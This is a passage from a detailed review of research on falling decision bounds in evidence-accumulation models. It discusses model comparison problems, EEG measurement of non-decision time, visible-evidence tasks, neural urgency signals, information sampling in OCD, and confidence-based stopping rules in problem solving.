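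Kvam's third test concerns how easy the options are to tell apart. Suppose someone draws two red balls from an urn, putting the first back before drawing the second. If the urn was equally likely to be 55% red or 45% red, the chance that it is mostly red is now just under 60%. If the alternatives were 90% and 10%, the same draws make that chance nearly 99%. In a diffusion model that tracks these odds, an easier distinction should make responses both faster and more accurate, unless people also raise their bounds. In Kvam's experiment, easier distinctions improved accuracy but had little effect on response times. This result fits a single running total less well, though Kvam cautions that neither kind of model strictly requires a particular outcome.

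### A misleading comparison in choices about value

A model with the wrong assumptions can also make a falling bound look like something else. In *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026) reanalyzed an experiment by Vassena and colleagues. In the experiment, 22 people chose between two bundles of abstract pictures. They had learned what each picture was worth, between €0.10 and €0.80, and received the value of one picture from the bundle they chose. They earned nothing if they took longer than 750 milliseconds to respond.

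Vassena and colleagues concluded that people set a lower bound for hard choices to make sure they answer in time. Ritz and colleagues object that people who set a bound according to the values of the options must already know those values, so they hardly need to deliberate. They show that a bound that falls with time could explain the result. Hard choices take longer, so they end when the bound is lower. With the hyperbolic bound from the first section, a choice that takes a quarter of a second ends at a height of 1.33, and one that takes half a second ends at 1.2. Fitting a model with a separate fixed bound for each level of difficulty could therefore give a lower bound for hard choices.

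Ritz and colleagues also tested whether their method could identify the correct model. They simulated data from two fixed-bound models and one falling-bound model, then fitted all three to each simulated data set. The falling-bound model tended to score better even when a fixed bound had produced the data. But this bias was about ten times smaller than the advantage of falling bounds in the real data, so it can't explain the result. They used the deviance information criterion, which penalizes complexity differently from the BIC. As the previous section explained, the BIC can favor a fixed bound when the fall is slight. Researchers therefore need simulations to find out which way a comparison is biased.

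A leaky competing accumulator, in which the two options' totals suppress each other, fitted the group's responses better than the best diffusion model tested. It used eight parameters instead of fourteen and did not need a bound that depended on difficulty. This supports separate totals for the two options, but it does not show that the bound is fixed, because the accumulator's bound could also fall with time.

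### How non-decision time distorts the bound

A researcher who has chosen the right kind of model may still be unable to estimate its bound. As noted in the first section, errors in non-decision time matter when the bound falls, and a short calculation shows how much.

Suppose the bound is a/(1 + ct), but the researcher's estimate of non-decision time is too short by δ seconds. Every decision then appears to last δ seconds longer than it did. To give each decision its correct final height, she needs a different hyperbolic bound, with

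starting height = a/(1 - cδ)

speed of fall = c/(1 - cδ)

For a bound that starts at 1.5 with c = 3, an error of a tenth of a second raises the starting height to 2.14 and c to 4.3, so the new bound falls faster. It is still at the same height as the original when the person responds. The match isn't perfect, because the evidence has an extra tenth of a second to build up, but the difference may be undetectable in noisy data.

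Exponential and linear bounds are less sensitive, because the same kind of error changes their starting height but not how fast they fall.

Several studies have found that researchers often cannot recover the parameters of falling bounds from choices and response times, especially when the bound is curved. The Weibull function is particularly difficult because a change in one of its three parameters can offset a change in another.

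Non-decision time is also hard to measure from behavior. In another part of their study, Zhang and colleagues estimated bounds for three people who had each judged the brightness of about 8,000 displays. The estimates used only the displays with equal numbers of black and white dots. They subtracted each person's fastest response time as a rough measure of non-decision time. Even the fastest response includes some deliberation, so this probably subtracts too much. The estimated bounds stayed level for a long time and then dropped sharply, but Zhang and colleagues regard them as indicative rather than definitive.

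### Measuring non-decision time with EEG

In 2026, a group of researchers addressed this problem by adding a measurement of non-decision time to the model. They used electroencephalography (EEG) recordings of electrical activity at the scalp. With a statistical method, they found brief patterns that recur on each trial and assigned them to stages such as visual processing, attention and the end of the decision. They measured each trial's decision time as the interval between the patterns that mark the start and end of deliberation, then subtracted it from the response time to get the non-decision time.

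These measurements are noisy, so the model assumes only that their average equals the person's true average non-decision time. The computer then looks for parameters that make both the responses and the EEG measurements likely. This worked in simulations even when individual measurements had a standard deviation of 0.9 seconds. With 500 trials, the average of such measurements would typically be off by about 0.04 seconds.

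To test parameter recovery, the researchers simulated 1,000 data sets for each of several sample sizes:

| | Without measured non-decision time | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential bound | Starting height not recoverable with 1,000 trials | Start and speed of fall reliable with 100 trials |
| Hyperbolic bound | Starting height not recoverable and speed of fall poorly recovered with 1,000 trials | Speed of fall accurate with more than 250 trials |
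| Linear bound | Recoverable with more than 500 trials | Starting height reliable with 100 trials |

The ordinary model estimated drift rate and non-decision time well even with 100 trials, but it failed to recover the bound. A small error in non-decision time is enough to distort a curved bound. When the researchers deliberately added errors of up to 10%, estimates of the bound got worse, while estimates of drift rate hardly changed.

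The failure without EEG was partly due to the fitting method. Without EEG measurements, a neural network trained on 2.4 million simulated data sets recovered the bounds considerably better than that method did, especially the hyperbolic bounds. The network had an advantage because its training data used the same ranges of parameter values as the test data. Adding EEG measurements still improved its estimates.

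The researchers also tested whether their method would mistake drift variability for a falling bound. They simulated 1,000 people with fixed bounds and variable drift rates, then fitted a falling-bound model that did not allow for this variability. The estimated bound hardly fell in more than three quarters of cases, and its speed of fall exceeded 0.1 in only 5%. Accuracy alone would have been consistent with a falling bound, so response times must have prevented the error.

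The method still depends on identifying the right patterns in the EEG. If the measured non-decision time is too short, the estimated bound starts too high and falls too fast, as the algebra above predicts. If it is too long, the reverse happens. The researchers tested errors of up to 60 milliseconds in either direction, but only on data from falling bounds, so they did not test whether such an error could make a fixed bound appear to fall. An underestimate might, because it would leave an unexplained delay before the fastest responses, and a bound that starts high and then drops could produce a similar delay.

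### The two experiments

The researchers then applied the model to two existing experiments. In the first, 26 people saw two striped patches and chose the one with the higher contrast. Each person completed 1,120 trials and was told to be fast in half of them and accurate in the other half. A hyperbolic falling bound fitted best in both conditions. Most people's estimated bounds fell, even when they were told to be accurate.

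In the second experiment, 25 people judged the direction of moving dots, with a cue before each trial to favor either speed or accuracy. The experimenters had adjusted the coherence of the dots' motion so that each person was right about 80% of the time. A bound that fell exponentially fitted best, and most people's estimated bounds fell here too. People also had a deadline, which would give them a reason to lower their bounds.

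In both experiments, every falling-bound model fitted better than a fixed-bound model with drift variability, whether or not the fits used the EEG measurements. The fixed-bound model predicted too many very slow responses. In the contrast experiment, it did this mainly when people were trying to be fast rather than accurate. In the dot experiment, all the models fitted errors badly when people were trying to be fast, because many of those errors were quick. The models did not include variability in the starting point, which can produce quick errors.

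In the contrast experiment, the exponential model without EEG data implied that telling people to be fast did not change the starting height of their bounds. But with EEG data, both the exponential and hyperbolic models implied that the instruction lowered it.

The researchers also report that using EEG improved the fit to the choices and response times. But the ordinary model could have fitted those responses equally well with the same parameter values, so the improvement suggests that the fitting procedure didn't find that model's best fit. This is a reason to distrust some of the bounds estimated without EEG, but it isn't evidence that the model with EEG describes behavior better.

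### What better timing cannot settle

The EEG results make drift variability a less likely explanation for these two experiments, but they do not rule out the possibility that people keep a separate total for each option. Every model in the reanalysis assumed that people track the difference in evidence. If someone instead stops when one option reaches five points, knowing exactly how long she deliberated would only give the researcher a more precise estimate of her shrinking lead. A fixed bound could therefore still look like a collapsing one even if non-decision time were measured perfectly.

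A fairer comparison would fit fixed-bound accumulators to the same responses and EEG measurements. The contrast experiment could be especially useful because the difference between the patches was always 5%, while their overall contrast ranged from 5% to 95%. If each patch adds to its own total in proportion to its contrast, both totals should grow faster at high contrast, making responses quicker. The reanalysis instead used a lower drift rate at high contrast, on the assumption that a 5% difference becomes harder to see, and this should slow responses. The two effects could partly cancel, so the comparison would have to account for accuracy as well as speed.

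## Measuring the bound directly in behaviour and in the brain

If researchers can see a person's running total of evidence, they can measure her bound directly instead of inferring it from how often and how fast she responds. Some experiments show the total on a screen, and others record brain activity that appears to track it. In both cases, researchers read off the level at the moment of choice, and a lower level on slower decisions suggests that the bound has fallen.

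### The pigeon task

In an experiment published in 2026, participants watched a pigeon wander across a screen between two piles of seeds. The pigeon started in the middle and took a random step every 200 milliseconds, drifting on average towards one of the piles. Participants pressed a key as soon as they were ready to say which pile it would reach.

The pigeon's position on the screen is the sum of all its steps, so it is the running total X of the diffusion model. Its distance from the middle when the participant commits is her bound on that trial. Because the display shows a single net total, a race between two separate totals is unlikely to produce a false collapse.

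The researchers still had to allow for the time it takes to press a key. For each participant, they tried delays of zero to four steps and kept the one at which the pigeon was most often on the side the participant chose. The best delay was usually one or two steps, or 200 to 400 milliseconds. The method estimates the bound poorly for very short decisions, because after one or two steps the pigeon's position depends mostly on the size of those steps, wherever the bound is. The researchers used simulations to correct for this and excluded decisions of one or two steps when they calculated how the bound changed over time.

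Three separate groups of 60 people took part online. Each block of trials lasted 600 steps, which included one step to start each trial and every step spent watching, so watching one pigeon for longer left less time for the others.

The main test of the bound's shape came from a block in which every trial was equally hard, a correct response earned one coin and an error lost four. Guessing would lose 1.5 coins per trial on average, and participants had to be right more than 80% of the time to come out ahead. The typical bound stayed nearly level. Its median slope was -0.01 standard deviations per step, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations over four seconds at five steps per second. The standard deviation is that of each participant's measured bounds across trials. This variation was no larger than in simulated data from a participant with a single fixed bound, so most of it was probably measurement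 error.

A level bound is also the best policy when difficulty is known and each step carries the same penalty, so this block shows only that people can keep their bounds steady when they should. In the other blocks, they had reasons to change their bounds.

When errors had no penalty, the best policy was to guess quickly. When an error cost four coins, the best bound was about 0.4 of the way from the middle to the edge of the screen. Participants raised their bounds between these blocks by a median of 0.08 of that distance. In a third block, the penalty for an error was 30 steps instead of coins. Participants could then earn about the same with a wide range of bounds, and they did not consistently change theirs. People with low bounds in one block also tended to have low bounds in the next.

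Participants may have had little reason to look for the best bound. The paper describes their bonus in two ways, as proportional to the coins they earned and as $1 for each block in which they earned at least 80% of what the best bound would earn. Under the 80% rule, someone whose bound already earned that much would gain nothing by improving it.

When difficulty changed from one block to the next, participants let the pigeon move farther before committing in the harder block. This was true even among decisions that took the same amount of time, so a bound that depended only on elapsed time could not explain the difference.

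When easy and hard trials came in random order, participants used about the same bound for both, and it hardly fell. Its median slope was -0.002 per step, compared with -0.012 when all trials were equally hard. The theory of mixed difficulty predicts a steeper fall in the mixed block if the hard trials are close to toss-ups. The observed difference was in the opposite direction, although it could have been due to chance. This is evidence against people automatically lowering their bounds when difficulty varies. It is weaker evidence about whether they would do so for a worthwhile gain, because the researchers suspect many different bounds would have earned nearly the same reward.

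For the third group, the evidence became either clearer or noisier on every trial in two of their blocks, at a moment signalled by an on-screen countdown. The researchers set this moment at each participant's typical response time, so that about half of that participant's decisions would end before it. For the median participant, it was usually between 1.5 and 2 seconds.

If the evidence was about to become clearer, a participant could earn more by raising her bound at the change. If it was about to become noisier, a participant with a high bound could earn more by lowering it, because waiting would be less useful, but one with a very low bound could still gain from watching a few more steps.

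After the change, participants had higher bounds when the evidence had improved than when it had deteriorated. In blocks without a change, late decisions ended at about the same bound whether the evidence was clear or noisy, so evidence quality alone doesn't explain the difference. Participants tended to shift their bounds in the direction that would earn them more, but the correlations were weak (0.34 when the evidence improved and 0.26 when it deteriorated). Both the actual shift and the shift that would earn more depend on the bound before the change, so errors in measuring that bound could produce part of the correlation.

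These results support Barendregt and colleagues' prediction that bounds can move in either direction within a decision. They also show a limit to people's foresight, since participants started with about the same bounds whether or not a change was coming, and adjusted them around the time of the change.

The pigeon task removes much of what makes ordinary decisions difficult. The screen adds up the evidence, so participants don't have to remember it and none of it leaks away. They can choose a spot on the screen and wait for the pigeon to reach it, which may make a fixed bound unusually easy to maintain. Most decisions took only a few seconds. People who must find the evidence and judge its importance might behave differently, even if they aimed for the same policy.

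### The canoe task

Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2018), in *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, used a similar display, in which a canoe moved left or right every half second and participants decided which of two flags it would reach. On easy trials, the canoe moved in the correct direction more consistently, and the rewards and penalties were larger.

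In the first experiment, participants completed 40 one-minute blocks, and a cue told them whether each trial would be easy or hard. Their best policy was to use a much lower bound on hard trials, which took longer and paid less. Several participants never learned this. The researchers compared ten models of how people adjusted their bounds after feedback, and models with bounds that changed over time fitted better than those with constant bounds.

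The second experiment left out the cue. The best policy was a single falling bound for all trials, since a long wait suggested that the trial was hard and therefore worth little. But according to the model comparison, participants watched for a while to work out the difficulty and then chose a bound to suit it.

This strategy can be hard to distinguish from a falling bound. Suppose a participant uses a high bound once she recognizes that a trial is easy and a low one once she recognizes that it is hard. Hard trials are more common among slow decisions than fast ones, so her average bound will be lower for them even though neither bound falls. A visible total gives researchers one point on the bound per trial, but they still need a model to decide whether points from different trials lie on the same curve.

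In the pigeon task, people used about the same bound for easy and hard trials when the two were mixed in random order. Participants in the canoe task did not, possibly because of the different stakes. Their hard trials were worth less as well as being slower, so they had more reason to identify a hard trial.

### Urgency in monkeys' neurons

In most decisions, the running total of evidence isn't visible, so neuroscientists have looked for one in the brain. In *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* (2014), Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen trained two monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots and report it by looking at one of two targets. They recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where some neurons become active before the monkey looks at a particular place.

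The researchers encouraged speed by giving the reward immediately after a correct response. To encourage accuracy, they withheld it until 600 to 800 milliseconds after the dots appeared, so responding very fast did not bring the reward sooner. The monkeys took about 170 milliseconds longer when the reward was delayed and made fewer errors. A fixed-bound model fitted to their behaviour implied that they required 43% less evidence when speed was encouraged, with a reduction of 58% in one monkey and 23% in the other.

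The activity of the 70 recorded neurons rose faster when the dots moved more strongly towards their target. Just before the monkey looked at that target, the activity reached about the same level regardless of motion strength, decision time or pressure to be fast. This does not establish that the bound on evidence was fixed, because the activity reflected more than evidence.

To separate urgency from evidence, the researchers averaged the neural activity over all motion strengths and both directions, so that evidence for the two directions should roughly cancel out. The remaining activity grew with time and was higher when the task rewarded speed. Churchland and colleagues had reported a similar signal in 2008.

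A common level of activity at the moment of choice is therefore compatible with a falling evidence requirement. Suppose a neuron's activity is the sum of evidence and urgency, and the monkey commits when it reaches 10. The less urgency there is, the more evidence it takes to get there:

| Elapsed time | Urgency, accuracy favored | Evidence needed | Urgency, speed favored | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
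| Start | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| One unit | 3 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| Two units | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The activity is 10 at every choice in the table, but the evidence behind it ranges from 8 to 2. The additive urgency signal from the first section supplies the rest. Here, "bound" means the amount of evidence required for a choice, so the bound falls even though the level of activity that triggers a response stays the same.

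Hanks and colleagues then tested whether the signal they had measured could account for the monkeys' behaviour. They put it into a diffusion model and kept the model's other parameters the same under both reward schedules. The model accounted for 99% of the variation in one monkey's accuracy and average response times and 97% in the other's. It fit much better with only the growing part of the signal than with only the signal's starting level.

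This is a stricter test than an ordinary fit because the difference between the two bounds came from neural activity and could not be adjusted to fit the behaviour. However, the measurement covers only the early part of each decision. The researchers stopped measuring once half of the strongest-motion trials had ended, because the remaining trials would no longer be a balanced mixture. For slower decisions, they estimated the bound by extending a hyperbolic curve fitted to the earlier activity.

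### Preparing to respond under a deadline

In *Global gain modulation generates time-dependent urgency during perceptual choice in humans*, Murphy, Boonstra and Nieuwenhuis (2016) looked for the same pattern in 21 people judging moving dots. Participants could take as long as they liked in one condition and had 1.4 seconds in the other, where the penalty for missing the deadline was ten times the penalty for an error.

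With a 1.4-second deadline, median response time dropped from 1.19 to 0.70 seconds and accuracy from 87% to 78%. People missed the deadline on only 0.14% of trials, although 39% of their responses without a deadline had taken longer than 1.4 seconds. Accuracy under the deadline also fell steeply with response time, reaching chance (50.4%) by 1.4 seconds.

A low fixed bound could get almost every response in on time, but late responses would be about as accurate as early ones. Greater drift variability could make late responses less accurate, but it would also create more trials with almost no drift, which would often run past the deadline. Only a falling bound easily explains both the chance accuracy of late responses and the very few missed deadlines. Murphy and colleagues add that so few responses come close to the deadline that they hardly affect an ordinary model fit, which could help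 explain why earlier comparisons found little sign of falling bounds in people.

The researchers also recorded brain activity with EEG. Rhythmic activity of 8 to 14 cycles per second over the motor areas weakens as a person prepares to move, especially on the side opposite the hand they are about to use, so the researchers could track preparation of both hands at once. Preparation of the chosen hand reached the same level just before the response in both conditions, whether the decision was fast or slow. With a deadline, both hands were already more prepared before the dots appeared. The difference between the hands also shrank as responses got slower, as expected if growing urgency prepares both hands and reduces the evidence needed to respond.

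A race with fixed bounds could produce some of this without urgency. In the earlier example of a race to five points, the winner's lead is smaller in longer races even though only evidence is added. But then the difference between the hands should also have shrunk when people had no deadline, and it did not. Urgency is therefore the better explanation, although the evidence for shrinkage under the deadline was modest (p = 0.04).

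The best policy for this deadline would have kept the bound almost level and then dropped it steeply, but nearly everyone's urgency grew roughly in a straight line. People seem to have started giving up accuracy sooner than they needed to.

In a second group of 23 people, Murphy and colleagues measured pupil size, which tends to follow the activity of brain systems that control arousal. When people faced a deadline, their pupils were larger before the dots appeared and widened more during slower decisions. Without a deadline, the widening did not depend on response time. The researchers suggest that arousal makes neurons throughout the brain more responsive, which creates urgency. A simulated network produced urgency in this way, but it could also reproduce the main results when its memory for evidence was very short. The measurements therefore support urgency but do not settle how quickly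 evidence leaks from memory.

In *Cortical β Power Reflects a Neural Implementation of Decision Boundary Collapse*, Kirschner, Fischer and colleagues analyzed much larger samples of 863 and 119 people. Participants had 1.2 seconds to report the direction of an arrow while ignoring arrows on either side of it, which appeared slightly earlier and often pointed the other way. The difference in preparation between the two hands was again smaller for slow responses. In the sample of 863, a model with a falling bound also fit the choices and response times better than one with a fixed bound and variable drift.

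However, the fitted bound probably fell only slightly. The model used a Weibull bound that drops late and levels off at half its starting height. If its time parameter is in seconds, like the other times in the model, the average value of 2.41 implies that the bound had fallen by only about 6% at the deadline, or about 13% for someone whose value was one standard deviation lower. With 863 people and over 1,000 trials each, a model comparison can strongly favour a falling bound even when the fall is slight. The experiment also had no condition without time pressure, so the smaller difference between the hands on slow trials could partly reflect a race between two totals.

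*Hasty sensorimotor decisions rely on an overlap of broad and selective changes* (Derosiere, Thura and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence that is harder to explain as a race. The researchers stimulated people's motor cortex with magnetic pulses during the tokens task and measured how strongly their muscles responded. Participants answered with their index fingers, but the responses of leg muscles also grew as deliberation went on. A growing total for the left or right option doesn't readily account for this, because leg muscles play no part in either answer.

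Some of the increase may come from waiting itself making people readier to move, rather than from urgency. The effect of haste was also less general than a single urgency signal would suggest. When the penalty for errors was low and people decided faster, excitability increased on the side of the body they then used but not on the other, and some muscles near the chosen finger became less excitable.

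### A separate signal for the evidence

If urgency and evidence combine in the motor system, there should be a signal further upstream that contains only the evidence. The level of that signal at the moment of choice should fall as decisions get longer, even though motor preparation reaches a constant level.

Steinemann, O'Connell and Kelly (2018), in *Decisions are expedited through multiple neural adjustments spanning the sensorimotor hierarchy*, asked 16 people to judge which of two overlapping striped patterns had the higher contrast. A cue before each trial indicated whether to favor speed or accuracy. The researchers tracked motor preparation and the centro-parietal positivity, a voltage over the top and back of the head. This voltage rises as evidence accumulates, even in tasks that require no movement, so it is a plausible measure of the accumulated evidence before urgency is added.

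Motor preparation for the chosen hand again reached a constant level, regardless of contrast, response time or the instruction to be fast or accurate. The centro-parietal signal, however, reached a lower level for slower decisions, except among the very fastest responses, and accuracy fell in a similar way. The instruction to be fast raised motor preparation before the patterns changed but had no detectable effect on the starting level of the centro-parietal signal.

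This is the most direct neural evidence of a falling bound in people. Drift variability could explain why slow responses were less accurate, but under a fixed bound, slow responses should still have ended with as much accumulated evidence as fast ones. Steinemann and colleagues therefore conclude that drift variability was probably not the main cause of slow errors in their task, though there may have been some.

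The instruction to be fast also strengthened the brain's response to the difference in contrast, which improved accuracy and partly made up for the lower evidence requirement. A model that allows only the bound to change would not capture this effect. The rate at which accuracy fell with time did not clearly differ between the speed and accuracy conditions. Both had a deadline of 2.4 seconds, which may have led people to lower their bounds even when they were trying to be accurate.

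### Objections to reading a bound from brain signals

Measuring the bound requires knowing when the person committed to a choice. In the contrast experiment, muscles in the responding thumb became active about 135 milliseconds before the button click, but the centro-parietal signal kept rising after that. The researchers had planned to measure the signal about 100 milliseconds before the click, but this was too late for many decisions. When they repeated the analysis at other times, they found lower levels for slow responses in windows centered 130 milliseconds before the click or later. If people keep processing evidence after committing, these measurements would be too high, especially after an instruction to be fast, when the signal peaked later.

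The signal's size can also be a misleading measure of the evidence. The centro-parietal voltage is positive whichever option is ahead, even when the person is about to make an error, so its average over many decisions near chance accuracy can be well above zero when the net evidence for the correct option is close to zero.

Signals over the motor areas have a different problem, because preparing a movement involves more than weighing evidence. In the flanker study, Kirschner and colleagues compared correct responses of equal speed. The difference in signal between the hands was larger when all the arrows pointed the same way than when they conflicted, because the unused hand was less prepared when the arrows agreed. Their model used the same bound for both kinds of trial and did not predict this. Someone who treated the difference between the hands as a pure measure of the bound would conclude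 that the bound depended on the surrounding arrows.

Activity in a single brain area may not be what ends a decision. In *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018) describe the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) as a place where decisions can be observed, though they need not be made there. Inactivating LIP has effects that vary from task to task, but it has never severely impaired performance. Activity builds up in a similar way in many other areas.

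The level of activity at the moment of choice can even move in the opposite direction from the bound. In a visual search experiment that O'Connell and colleagues review, neurons in the frontal eye field, another area involved in eye movements, were more active at the moment of choice when monkeys were under pressure to be fast. If this activity level were the bound, hurried monkeys would have required more evidence. The researchers could explain both the activity and the behaviour by assuming that neurons in the brainstem add up the output of the frontal eye field, with some leak, until their own total reaches a fixed level. The same activity can therefore imply different bounds, depending on how researchers assume later neurons process it.

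Brain recordings also raise a difficulty for drift variability, the main alternative to falling bounds. If the variability comes from the sensory neurons that supply the evidence, their activity should be unusually favorable to one option throughout some trials. O'Connell and colleagues report that fluctuations in the brain area that responds to motion typically last less than a tenth of a second. This does not rule out drift variability, because the brain could still give the same sensory activity more weight on some trials than on others.

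The recordings also do not show that urgency is present in every decision. When people monitor a display for a target that can appear at any time, the centro-parietal signal reaches about the same level for fast and slow responses. Steinemann and colleagues suggest that urgency does not build up in these tasks because people do not know when the evidence will begin or when they have missed it.

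## Judgements that last minutes

Most of the decisions described so far take a few seconds at most. On slower tasks, such as solving a word puzzle, people have time to notice how long they have been working and consider whether to continue. Psychologists have studied when people stop by having them collect information one piece at a time and by asking them to rate their confidence as they work. People usually settle for less certainty as they go on, but it is often unclear whether they have begun to require less evidence.

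### Buying information

In the older experiments mentioned earlier, people bought information one unit at a time from a limited supply, and each unit cost more than the last. The limited supply and the rising cost can both make a falling bound the best policy.

Suppose a person can win $10 for a correct answer, and each unit of information points to the correct option 60% of the time. If the evidence is even, one more unit raises her chance of being correct from 50% to 60%, so it is worth $1. If one option leads by one unit, the next unit is worth much less, because it helps only if it cancels the lead and she then buys another to break the tie. At 25 cents a unit, she should keep buying until one option leads by two. At 50 cents, a lead of one is enough, and above a dollar she should guess without buying any. So if the price rises during the decision, she should settle for a smaller lead.

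A limited supply of information has a similar effect, even when the information is free. Suppose she must say which of two colors is more common among 25 face-down cards, and she turns cards over until she is certain. She needs 13 cards of one color, so this works like the earlier race to five points. Her final lead is 13 if the first 13 cards all match, but only 1 if she needs all 25. Her bound on net evidence therefore falls as she turns over more cards, although she is equally certain whenever she stops and never becomes impatient.

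In the experiments by Pitz, by Busemeyer and Rapoport, and by Wallsten that Boehm and colleagues cite, people moved in the direction that theory recommends, but they did not necessarily require the best amount of evidence at each step.

### Turning over cards

In *Increased decision thresholds enhance information gathering performance in juvenile Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)*, Hauser, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017) gave the 25-card task to 16 adolescents with OCD and 16 without it. In the first ten games, a correct answer earned 100 points and an error lost 100, however many cards the participant had opened. In the next ten, a correct answer earned 250 points minus 10 for each opened card. A wait after each game evened out the games' lengths, so deciding quickly didn't end the session sooner.

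When opening cards carried no penalty, participants had no reason within the game to stop before they were certain, which took at least 13 cards. The adolescents without OCD still stopped after 12.9 cards on average, while those with OCD opened 18.1. When each card carried a penalty, the averages were 6.8 and 8.8, respectively.

The patients earned more points overall (1,929 compared with 1,406), mostly in the games where cards had a price. Luck may be part of the reason. The researchers had fixed the order of the colors in advance, and an answer was least likely to be correct after about five cards, when many of the other participants stopped. In simulations with shuffled cards, the patients' strategy still earned more, but the advantage was larger when the cards were free.

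To explain why people stopped, the researchers fitted a model in which a participant compares the value of answering now with the value of opening another card. Opening a card also carries a subjective cost, which represents impatience, effort or anything else that makes continuing unpleasant. The model fitted better when this cost started small and then rose steeply than when it was the same for every card. In the free games, the cost was halfway through its rise at about the 16th card for the adolescents without OCD and the 22nd for those with it. The fitted bound fell in both groups but stayed higher in those with OCD.

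A second study found much the same in adults without a diagnosis. In *Increased decision thresholds trigger extended information gathering across the compulsivity spectrum*, Hauser, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017) compared 20 people who reported many obsessive-compulsive symptoms with 20 who reported few. The groups had similar levels of anxiety and depression. When the cards were free, the more compulsive group opened about five more before deciding, and their bound fell later. They also won more points, though not more points per unit of time. When the cards had a price, the groups didn't clearly differ. Participants adjusted to the price in the right direction but didn't take full account of it, so they opened more cards than the best policy would have.

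The limited supply of cards would make the bound fall in this task even without urgency, so a falling bound alone is not evidence of impatience. Better evidence of impatience is that a model with a rising cost fitted the choices better than one with a constant cost, and that the bound fell at different times in groups with the same supply of cards. Both results depend on the model. In the study of adolescents, ten games per condition were too few to measure each participant's bound directly, so the researchers simulated 1,000 players for each participant and recorded the leads at which those players stopped. The task also cannot show whether the cost follows elapsed time, effort or the number of cards. One advantage of the task is that opened cards stay visible, so participants can't lower their apparent bound by forgetting evidence.

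People may not need much practice to start lowering a bound. Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2018) analyzed the canoe task further in *A Neuro-Fuzzy Model of Time-Varying Decision Boundaries*. They estimated that most participants' bounds already changed over time in the first one-minute block, before participants could have learned the best policy. The researchers suggest that participants followed rough rules, such as responding early if the canoe is already far from the center and waiting if it is close and little time has passed. A person who also knows that she shouldn't spend too long on one trial would accept a shorter distance later in the trial. People could apply similar rules to an unfamiliar task that takes minutes.

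### Accepting less confidence

Research on how people judge and manage their own thinking also has a version of the fixed bound. In the discrepancy reduction model, which Nelson and Narens described in 1990, a person chooses a target level of confidence and works until she reaches it. Her final confidence should then be about the same whether she took ten seconds or two minutes. In many tasks, however, people are less confident in the answers that took them longer. Ackerman, Binah-Polak and Lauterman (2023) point out in *Metacognitive Effort Regulation across Cultures* that the model also doesn't cover problems on which confidence stops rising, since someone stuck at 30% with a target of 80% would never stop working.

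Ackerman's diminishing criterion model has two stopping rules. Under the first, a person submits an answer once her confidence reaches a criterion, which falls as she works. Her confidence can rise in the meantime, but because the criterion is falling, answers that take longer are submitted with less confidence. Under the second, she stops when she reaches a personal time limit, however confident she is.

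Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, tested this by asking people to rate their confidence while they worked. In the first experiment, 44 students solved puzzles in which they had to find a word that goes with each of three others, such as "apple" for "pine", "crab" and "sauce". A confidence scale appeared after three seconds and another every 15 seconds after that, with up to five on the screen. Participants could type an answer at any time, and then rated their confidence in it from 0% to 100%. Half of them could also answer "don't know".

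Participants without the "don't know" option took 42 seconds per problem on average. Those with the option took 29 seconds on problems they answered and 57 seconds before choosing "don't know", so they mostly used it after a long attempt. Ackerman divided each person's problems into quarters by how long they took. Confidence rose while people worked on a problem, but final confidence was lower in the slower quarters.

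People seem to have stopped late in a problem at a level of confidence that had not been enough to stop them earlier. In the group that could answer "don't know", first confidence ratings averaged 33% on problems in the second-fastest quarter, and people kept working. In the slowest quarter, final ratings also averaged 33%, but people submitted their answers.

A second experiment gave 40 students 12 problems that often lead people to a wrong answer. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. The wrong answer can feel obviously right, and only six of the 20 people who had the "don't know" option used it. Confidence was higher than in the first experiment, but it again rose during each problem and was lower for slower answers.

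Ackerman's fuller account, *The diminishing criterion model for metacognitive regulation of time investment* (2014), attributes the link between slow answers and low confidence to people deliberately lowering their criterion. Other researchers had explained the link by fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind, arguing that people take their own slowness as a sign that they are probably wrong. The ratings made during each problem count against the simplest version of the fluency explanation, in which confidence falls as the minutes pass, because even on the hardest problems confidence stayed low but did not fall below its starting level.

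### Personal time limits and later tests

The second stopping rule has received less attention than the first. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) used data from the 2014 paper to calculate the longest time each person spent on a problem. This maximum averaged about 75 seconds for submitted answers and 70 seconds for "don't know". These figures are compatible with a personal limit of a little over a minute but don't establish one, since any set of response times has a longest value. A more informative result is that the slowest answers took about as long in groups that could opt out as in groups that had to answer everything.

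A time limit also changes how time should relate to confidence. Time should increase as final confidence decreases, but only up to the limit, when people submit their best guess whether their confidence is 10% or 30%. Ackerman, Torgovitsky and Yom-Tov tested the prediction of a curved relationship on problem solving and real-life web searches in *Using confidence and consensuality to predict time invested in problem solving*. Ackerman cites the web searches as part of the evidence for the model outside the laboratory. The limit seems to depend on what people believe about the value of effort. In a study by Ackerman and Levontin, people who had read half a page claiming that hard tasks develop intelligence spent longer on problems where more thinking could help.

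The 2026 paper adds a third stopping rule, a level of confidence below which people give up. It draws on three experiments with 596 participants, who answered each question, rated their confidence and then chose whether to submit the answer or opt out. In most groups, participants gained as much for a correct answer as they lost for an error. Two experiments used multiple-choice analogies, such as "chick is to hen as calf is to cow", and the third used general-knowledge questions with numerical answers. The table compares two groups that could opt out by choosing "I don't know".

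| | Analogies | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between time and confidence, submitted answers | -0.29 | 0.06 |
| Average time, submitted answers | 11.9 s | 20.1 s |
| Average time, opted-out answers | 17.3 s | 16.8 s |
| Share of answers opted out | 13% | 41% |
| Average confidence, opted-out answers | 39% | 30% |

People gave up at about the same level of confidence however long they had been working. This held for both kinds of question and under several reward schemes. But the criterion for submitting an answer fell over time only on the analogies. On the knowledge questions, people were about as confident in slow answers as in fast ones, as expected if the criterion were fixed.

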